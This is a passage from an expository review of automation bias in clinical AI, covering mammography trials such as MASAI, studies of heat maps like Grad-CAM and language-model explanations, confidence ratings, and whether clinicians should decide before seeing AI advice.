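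Taib's readers did better with AI even on the 14 healthy examinations that the system wrongly marked, where their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report on the same study, shows one of these examinations. The system put three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area without AI, and two did so with it. Readers may have taken a low score as weak evidence that the area was healthy.

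Both results could also have arisen because readers were less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, which would lead them to catch fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Every reader did the round without AI first, so the experiment's design cannot rule this out. The 26 cancers that the system marked provide a check, because a general reluctance to recall patients would have made readers miss more of those too, whereas reliance on the marks would not.

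The drop from 71% to 39% also doesn't measure the effect on screening as a whole, because it applies only to cancers that the system missed. These made up 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set, probably a far larger share than a hospital would see. If a system misses one cancer in ten, the same drop on those would mean about three more undetected cancers in every hundred. Better detection of the other ninety could make up for that.

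The researchers advise manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks, but to avoid adding marks. Readers spent a median of 34 seconds on examinations with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. However, the usual way to make a given program miss fewer cancers is to lower the score at which a mark appears, which adds marks. Experience with the first generation suggests that readers also pay less attention to each mark when there are many.

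### Wrong suggestions about the whole examination

A mark shows a reader where to look, and she can then judge that spot for herself. Some systems also propose an overall rating. Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS, whose main categories run from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer). Each category is linked to a next step, and a rating of 4 or above usually leads doctors to consider a biopsy.

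In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
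| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the software gets right could hardly tell beginners from experts. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many cases right as the inexperienced, but still got more than half wrong. The inexperienced were also the most easily led into rating a mammogram too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

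The suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 later cases, or 70%. If the rates in the table apply to those 40, the formula for a user and a system working together gives the inexperienced radiologists an accuracy of about 62% (0.70 × 79.7% + 0.30 × 19.8%). They would have reached 70% by copying every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists would have reached about 71%, because they corrected only slightly more wrong suggestions than they overrode correct ones.

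The radiologists never rated these mammograms without suggestions, so the gap between the two columns includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. Some wrong ratings also matter more than others. Confusing categories 1 and 2 usually makes no difference to the patient, since both mean no sign of cancer, but confusing 2 and 4 can lead to a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy.

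The system was also a simulation, with an error rate of 30% in the later cases. This could have biased the result in either direction. Frequent errors could have made the radiologists more cautious, in which case they might follow the rare errors of a good system even more readily. But the ten correct suggestions at the start were meant to build trust, and careless ratings would not harm any patients, both of which could have made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses that need further testing, which seems right for the exact percentages. There is better support for the finding that even very experienced radiologists sometimes follow wrong advice, because Taib's group found much the same with a real system.

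In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test any of these measures, or explanations such as heat maps.

### More cancers with fewer readings in Sweden

The best evidence that AI can help in actual screening comes from the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In Sweden two radiologists normally read each examination independently, and if either flags it, two radiologists discuss whether to recall the woman. Double reading takes a lot of work, but *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a British trial report from 2008, notes that two readers detect more small cancers than one.

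The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the system gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could also use the system to help detect suspicious findings.

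First-generation CAD added marks to a reading that otherwise stayed the same, so every false mark added reading time. In MASAI, the score also determines how many radiologists read an examination. Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If each reading counts equally, only about 12% of examinations went to a second radiologist. Low scores are nearly always right, so giving those examinations a single reading saves work, and the second radiologist reads the examinations most likely to show cancer.

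*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. An important measure was the number of interval cancers, which are detected between screening rounds. The counts here are from NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
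| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Unlike the studies of older CAD, the trial found higher sensitivity with no loss of specificity, and it did so with far fewer readings.

The trial was designed to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI was not more than 20% higher than with double reading. The estimated rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is below the 20% limit, so the trial met its aim, though narrowly. Because the interval also includes higher rates with AI, the trial doesn't establish the 12% reduction that several news reports described. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but the researchers report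 these differences only descriptively.

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer surfaced in the following two years. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. The next screening round might have caught some of them at a later stage, when treatment is harder. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment without benefit. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The higher sensitivity doesn't show how many of the additional cancers were overdiagnosed, because finding those also raises sensitivity.

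Some radiologists in MASAI may still have shown automation bias, passing over a cancer they would have seen without AI because it had a low score. The trial compared two complete ways of working, and the AI-supported one found more cancers even after any such losses. The result may also depend on how experienced the radiologists are. According to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. In Dratsch's experiment, experienced radiologists were the least likely to follow wrong suggestions. MASAI did not really test the risk of relying on beginners for single readings.

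Other programmes use AI as an independent reader. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced the second radiologist. The change halved independent human readings and kept cancer detection at about the same level. However, 38% more examinations needed arbitration, in which radiologists settle a disagreement between the two readings.

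### How the mix of cases changes a reader's threshold

Sorting examinations by risk also changes how often a radiologist sees a cancer. Wolfe calculates that if AI removed half of all examinations as low-risk, the prevalence of cancer among the rest would only double, from 0.4% to 0.8%. He wonders whether radiologists would behave as if prevalence had risen much more.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested a far more extreme case, using 758 old Swedish examinations, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists read them in pairs, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The radiologists did not know how many cancers there were. The researchers set the AI's threshold beforehand to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

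| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists caught many more of the cancers than the original screeners had, and they recalled a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set and lowered their threshold for recall. The original screeners were different people and knew the women's symptoms and biopsy history, so the number of cancers in the set may not explain the whole difference.

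Using the AI then moved the radiologists' threshold for recalling women back towards its own. They missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many false alarms one would accept to find a cancer. Half the women in this set had cancer, so the results can't show whether the trade-off would be worthwhile in a screening programme, where far fewer women have cancer.

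Nearly all the changes went in one direction. The two readers of each examination changed their minds from "suspicious" to "not suspicious" 168 times between them, and the other way only six times. Of the 168 changes, 111 were right and 57 dismissed a cancer. The readers gave way mostly where the evidence was weak. The first reader dropped her suspicion in 29% of cases with architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance in the pattern of the tissue, but in only 8% of cases with calcifications, which are easier to point to. (Two radiologists shared the first reader's role, so these percentages combine their decisions.)

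Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift in threshold from automation bias that produces more errors of every kind. They suggest that a programme could use the shift deliberately, for example to reduce large differences between radiologists in how many women they recall. That would be useful if the AI's threshold is well chosen. Whoever sets the threshold also has some influence on which women get recalled, even though a radiologist makes each decision.

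However, readers don't always defer more to a machine than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, which discusses ScreenTrustCAD, also reports an experiment in which second readers saw a first opinion from either AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. But final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because, at the chosen threshold, the AI raised more false alarms than the human readers did.

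### Residents and their confidence

Evidence on older software does not clearly show that radiologists in training gain the most from AI, even though they have the most to learn. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* compared seven breast radiologists with 13 residents on 100 sets of images. Computer-aided detection (CAD) raised the radiologists' sensitivity from 81.1% to 84.3% and the residents' from 75.4% to 78.0%, so the residents gained no more than the radiologists.

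In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they saw their first ratings again, together with the AI's output, and could revise them. The study asked them why they changed their ratings. Two expert radiologists had agreed on a reference rating for each breast.

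The residents changed 216 of their 2,230 ratings. Of these changes, 131 brought them closer to the experts and 80 took them further away. The changes mostly followed the AI's findings. When it reported high suspicion, residents raised 63 ratings and lowered three, and when it found nothing, they raised 12 and lowered 67. However, the AI analysed only the ordinary two-dimensional images, while the residents also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. The residents were therefore lowering ratings in response to an analysis based on less imaging than they had themselves.

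The benefit was clearest for ratings of 4 or 5. Of the cases that the experts rated 4 or 5, residents did the same for 72.0% without AI and 82.3% with it, and they did not give more of these ratings unnecessarily. Exact agreement with the experts over the whole scale hardly changed, rising from 46.6% to 47.6%.

Confidence rose much more than agreement. The share of ratings that residents felt confident about (4 or 5 on a five-point scale) rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. In 325 cases, residents kept their rating and changed only their confidence. They said they trusted the AI over their initial judgement in 271 of these cases, and that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked in only 18. When they changed the rating itself, they gave these two reasons about equally often.

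The study compared residents with expert opinion, not biopsy results. It also had no group that read the images a second time without AI, so some of the added confidence may come simply from seeing the same case again. But the reasons residents gave suggest that many of them took the AI's agreement as confirmation without finding anything new in the image. Residents were most likely to revise a rating when they were unsure, changing 27.0% of the ratings they had given a confidence of 2 and only 3.6% of those they had given a 5. A second look is most useful in these doubtful cases, but residents are also least able to tell when the AI is wrong in them.

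## Heat maps and written reasons tested on clinicians

In most experiments so far, explanations have done little to help clinicians reject wrong advice from diagnostic software. Developers add explanations partly because a radiologist who can see why the software reached its answer may be better able to reject the answer when it is wrong. Some regulators want clinicians to be able to see the basis of the software's advice, partly for the same reason.

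Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether explanations make users safer. Suppose software is right in 80% of cases, and an added explanation leads users to follow five more of every 100 right answers but catch five fewer of every 100 wrong ones. Their accuracy rises by three percentage points (0.80 × 5 − 0.20 × 5), even though they miss more of the software's errors. An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and report those cases separately.

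### From scan to heat map

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is one of the most widely used ways to make a heat map. It works on neural networks that pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer detects many patterns and, for each one, produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, which shows how strongly the pattern appears at each position. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to larger structures. The network then combines the last feature maps into a score for each possible diagnosis.

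To explain the score for one diagnosis, Grad-CAM first works out how much each pattern contributed to it:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here *c* is the diagnosis and yᶜ is its score. Aᵏ is the feature map for pattern *k*, and Aᵏᵢⱼ is its value in row *i* and column *j*. The gradient ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is how fast the score changes when that value rises slightly. The two sums add the gradients over all rows and columns, and dividing by Z, the number of positions in the grid, gives their average. This average, αₖᶜ, is the pattern's weight. It is positive if more of the pattern would raise the score and negative if more would lower it.

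Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds them up:

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result, Lᶜ, is the heat map, which the program enlarges to the size of the scan and lays over it in colour.

An invented example with two patterns and four positions shows the calculation:

| Position | Pattern 1 (weight 0.5) | Pattern 2 (weight −0.5) | Weighted sum | Heat map |
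| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |

The heat map highlights only the top left corner. The network found evidence against the diagnosis on the right-hand side, but the map is blank there, as it would be if the network had found nothing.

The map is also coarser than it looks. ResNet, a common type of network, reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a grid of 7 × 7 positions, so each position covers 32 × 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid produces smooth patches of colour but adds no detail.

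### Why the right place can still be the wrong reason

Suppose that software wrongly classifies a harmless nodule as cancer, and the heat map highlights the nodule. The network may have responded to the nodule's edge, size or brightness, or to an overlapping scar, and the map would look much the same in each case. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that clinicians assume the model used the feature they would have used. A map that highlights the right place can therefore make a wrong classification look well founded.

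Heat maps are more useful when they highlight an area that any radiologist can see has nothing to do with the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays was partly responding to the metal markers that staff place at the edge of the image. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals, so the markers helped predict pneumonia in the training data.

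Heat maps help least when a network misses disease, because there may be nothing relevant to highlight. If the network finds no tumour, a blank map gives the radiologist no more information than an unmarked scan.

All this assumes that the map reflects what the network did. Sánchez notes that explanations computed after a prediction are approximations. They can change when the image changes very slightly, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

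In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps by replacing a trained network's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. This erased what the network had learned, so a map that reflected that learning should have changed completely. Grad-CAM passed the test. Some other methods, such as guided backpropagation, failed because their maps hardly changed. Those maps mostly traced edges in the image, which can look convincing to a person whatever the network has learned.

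Passing is only a minimum requirement. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) ran a wider set of tests on eight heat-map methods using chest X-rays, including whether two separately trained networks of the same design produced similar maps. Each method failed at least one test.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) measured how well heat maps locate disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods they compared, but it did worse than radiologists, especially on findings that were small or had complex shapes. These results do not show whether the maps are faithful to the network, because a faithful map can miss the disease. For example, if a network relies on a metal marker to detect pneumonia, a faithful map should highlight the marker and not the pneumonia.

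### Clinicians given reasons for wrong advice

For *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues asked 92 radiologists to rate both breasts on 15 mammograms. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each breast and made eight of the 30 wrong, but the radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a real AI system. Some radiologists saw only the suggestions, some could also open a heat map, and others could open both a heat map and a bar chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass.

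Radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, a drop similar to the one Dratsch's group found. Neither the heat map nor the chart made a significant difference. The radiologists opened the heat maps in 83% of cases, usually before they looked at the suggestion, but opened the charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

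In a parallel experiment, every radiologist could open both explanations, and some first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both. The videos had no clear effect on accuracy either. A general warning to be more sceptical might have done harm, because the radiologists were wrong 70% of the time when they disagreed with a suggestion.

The lack of an effect is weaker evidence than the number of radiologists suggests. The researchers divided them among seven groups averaging 13 each, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Also, a senior radiologist, not a model, drew the heat maps, colouring the areas that looked most likely to be diseased. The experiment therefore shows how radiologists respond to a plausible picture, but not whether a model's own map could have exposed the model's mistakes.

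In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment with models that were wrong for a specific reason, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states; 226 saw heat maps with the predictions and 231 did not. They read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

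Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each type of advice, in percentage points:

| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from biased predictions was much larger than the benefit from standard ones, and heat maps removed little of it. Results for the biased model with and without heat maps differed by about two points, which could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval extends to a benefit of about seven points, though, so the experiment does not rule out that heat maps help somewhat. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that much work remains to develop explanations clinicians can understand.

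In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two forms of explanation for advice on chest X-rays in a study of 220 physicians, most of them radiologists. A local explanation highlights the part of the image that supports the advice, and a global one shows similar images from earlier cases.

| Advice | Accuracy with local explanations | Accuracy with global explanations |
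| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations helped physicians accept right advice but did not help them reject wrong advice. They also reduced the time physicians spent considering the advice. At these rates, local explanations would give higher overall accuracy with any system that is right more than a quarter of the time. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would therefore prefer them, and would miss that when the advice was wrong, physicians with either form of explanation still got about three quarters of cases wrong.

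### Separating the heat map from the verdict

Clinicians normally see an AI's advice and its explanation together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed a clinician's mind. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, showed the two separately. Their 94 participants were 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and in some hospitals also report on them. Each participant received three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21, and judged whether there was anything abnormal, first from the images alone, then with a heat map, and then with the AI's verdict and its confidence as a percentage.

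The AI was a real network that had performed well on laboratory images. It was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, so its own errors gave the researchers examples of wrong advice.

| | Images alone | With heat map | With heat map and verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points, all of it after participants saw the AI's verdict. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, mostly when they saw the heat map. Only the gain was statistically significant. Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3.

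The heat map significantly reduced participants' accuracy in examinations that contained an abnormality, from 65.9% to 57.6%. Accuracy rose to 72.4% once they had the verdict as well. The map may have drawn their attention away from the abnormality, or a map without a bright area may have reassured them.

Many participants looked at the X-rays on their phones, which probably explains some of their low accuracy. The heat map always came before the verdict, so the experiment can't show whether the verdict alone would have worked as well. A study of 35 neurosurgeons used the opposite order. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that each surgeon read 25 brain scans, and that average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, a further gain small enough to be due to chance.

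### Physicians outside their own specialty

Explanations most clearly helped physicians who were not trained in the task. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine written advice on chest X-rays. Some of the X-rays also had annotations that showed where to look. The annotations raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians to about the level of the radiologists, but had no clear effect on the radiologists.

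This makes sense if physicians learned something from the annotations that radiologists already knew. An emergency physician may not spot a small collapsed area of lung on her own, but may recognise it once she knows where it is. However, the physicians could equally have accepted the advice because the annotations made it look more authoritative. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because all the advice was correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, also found a benefit from explanations and has the same limitation.

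Physicians outside their specialty are probably the most vulnerable to a wrong annotation, because they have the least knowledge to contradict it. An earlier experiment by Gaube's group, which Sánchez cites, did test incorrect advice. The advice lowered physicians' accuracy by about the same amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Fluent reasons from language models

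A language model explains its diagnosis in ordinary prose, whether or not the diagnosis is right. Sánchez suggests that fluent, assured wording may convey more confidence than the answer warrants, although none of the studies he found tested this directly.

The trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training, which his review discusses, shows how much wrong advice can impair diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference works. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

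Graders scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which advice the physician had received. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

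The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger. Physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and access to other sources, which suggests that time and evidence are not enough if the user sees no reason to check.

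Every group worked with ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also did not vary the reasons physicians saw.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the AI's explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked them to give a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

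Step-by-step reasoning worked best. It raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI and by 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis. The paper concludes that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors, but the figures on how often they adopted its diagnoses only partly support this:

| Format | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
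| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

(For the list of five, the figures concern the diagnosis at the top.)

Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses just as often when they saw step-by-step reasoning as when they saw the diagnosis alone. The reasoning made the most difference when the model had reached the right diagnosis for faulty reasons. Radiologists adopted these diagnoses 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 81.2% of the time without it. This raised their accuracy, but it also suggests that errors in the reasoning did not deter them. A physician who checked each step might have found the fault and rejected a correct diagnosis.

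Some of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's output was correct. But they found no significant effect of the reasoning when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

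The list of five diagnoses did the most harm when its top diagnosis was wrong. This is surprising because doctors often draw up such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, which makes doctors less likely to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it. The comparison is uncertain because the list's top answer was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step answer in four. The wrong answers in the extra cases may have been especially tempting.

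A newer model than GPT-4 would probably make fewer errors, but the ones that remain may be harder for a radiologist to spot.

### Checking advice or agreeing with it

The results fit two accounts of what explanations do. Explanations may help people check the advice against the evidence, which should lead them to reject more wrong advice. Or they may mainly make people more willing to agree, in which case people should accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

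Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found the second pattern outside medicine, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* People judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. Explanations brought no further improvement, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

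In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people find the exit of a maze with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when an explanation made it easy to check. They did not benefit from explanations in easy mazes, where they could already check the answer without much help.

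A path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone can trace it and see at once whether it goes through a wall. Few of the explanations that researchers have tested on clinicians are this easy to check. A heat map over a nodule still leaves the radiologist with the difficult question of whether the nodule is cancer. The sentence "the pattern of enhancement suggests an abscess" is no easier to check, because she has to judge the pattern herself.

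The clinical experiments therefore mostly support the second account for the explanations hospitals are likely to have today, but they don't show that explanations can never help. When a language model cites a potassium level of 6.8 from yesterday's blood test, the physician can check the record in seconds, and if the result isn't there, she has good reason to distrust the rest of the explanation. This check would catch invented facts but not poor inferences from correct ones. None of the experiments described here tested it on its own.

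### Confidence scores and traffic lights

A confidence score can show a clinician which advice needs the most scrutiny, although it gives no reason for the advice. This works only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time. The network in Rainey's experiment was not well calibrated. It gave the wrong verdict on one examination with an abnormality, with 99.3% confidence. Participants' trust fell during the study from about 4 to 3.3 on a scale that ended at 5. They had evidently noticed that something was wrong, but they could not have used the score to tell which verdicts to reject.

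A score that doesn't come from the model itself may be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

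This trial provides some of the best evidence for a remedy, though the remedy did not explain the recommendation. The light gave physicians information from other models that they could not have learned from the recommendation's text. The trial tested the light and the accuracy figure together, so either could have produced the benefit, but the light seems the more likely cause because only it distinguished good advice from bad.

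However, the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than those a language model makes by itself. Models trained on much the same medical texts may make the same mistakes. All three could then rate a wrong recommendation highly, and a green light would make the physician less likely to question it.

### Who should decide first

Another way to protect a clinician's judgement is to have her commit to an answer before she sees the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this outside medicine, along with other designs that make people think before they accept an answer. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people least liked the designs that helped them most.

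In *Rams, hounds and white boxes* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues compared showing clinicians an AI's advice before and after they made their own decision. They tested 12 radiologists reading knee scans and 44 readers of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Readers were more accurate when they saw the advice first. Explanations had no effect or made performance worse, which the researchers call the white-box paradox.

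In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays, and had some of them record a provisional answer before they saw the AI's. Those who did so apparently became attached to their answers. They were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

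Deciding first thus has the opposite effect to explanations that encourage agreement. It may lead clinicians to reject more wrong advice, but also more right advice. In an invented example, it leads them to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong answers and five more of every 100 right ones. If the system is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points (0.30 × 20 − 0.70 × 5). If it is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls by 3.75 points. A hospital might still accept that loss to miss fewer cancers.

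Physicians have a further reason to keep the two opinions apart when the adviser is a language model. Radiology software normally analyses a scan without knowing what the radiologist thinks, but a physician may include her own suspicion in her question to a language model. In simulations with 21 models, 14 became significantly less accurate after receiving misleading reasoning from a clinician. If the model agrees with the physician, it may therefore be doing little more than repeating her first impression. She can avoid this by giving the model only the facts of the case and writing down her own diagnosis before she reads its answer.

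## Teaching users where a system fails

A radiologist who knows which kinds of cases her software gets wrong can decide how far to rely on an answer as soon as she sees what kind of case it concerns, without having to find each error from a heat map or a written explanation. But she first has to learn which kinds those are, either from the system's mistakes or from someone who has studied them, and the next software update may change them.

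### Learning from the system's mistakes

Some error boundaries are much easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call a boundary parsimonious if a short rule describes it, such as "wrong for young patients with low blood pressure". It becomes less parsimonious if the system also fails on old patients with high blood pressure. They call a boundary stochastic if the rule doesn't always hold, for example if the system gets one in ten of those young patients right.

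They tested both properties in a game on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing the answer earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers decided at random which features made an object defective, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

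One worker's record shows that this learning can be untidy. Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. After a costly mistake, she stopped accepting its verdicts on small red circles, but she then wrongly accepted several on small blue ones. She learned to override Marvin on those, wrongly accepted a verdict on a small red one again, and only then realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions before about the 45th object.

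Workers earned more when a single combination of features, such as red and square, accounted for all of Marvin's errors than when two combinations did. They earned less when the objects had more features to keep track of. When Marvin made errors only on objects with the error-prone features, the share of workers who chose the best action rose over time, even if Marvin got up to 30% of those objects right. When Marvin also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share stayed close to 50%.

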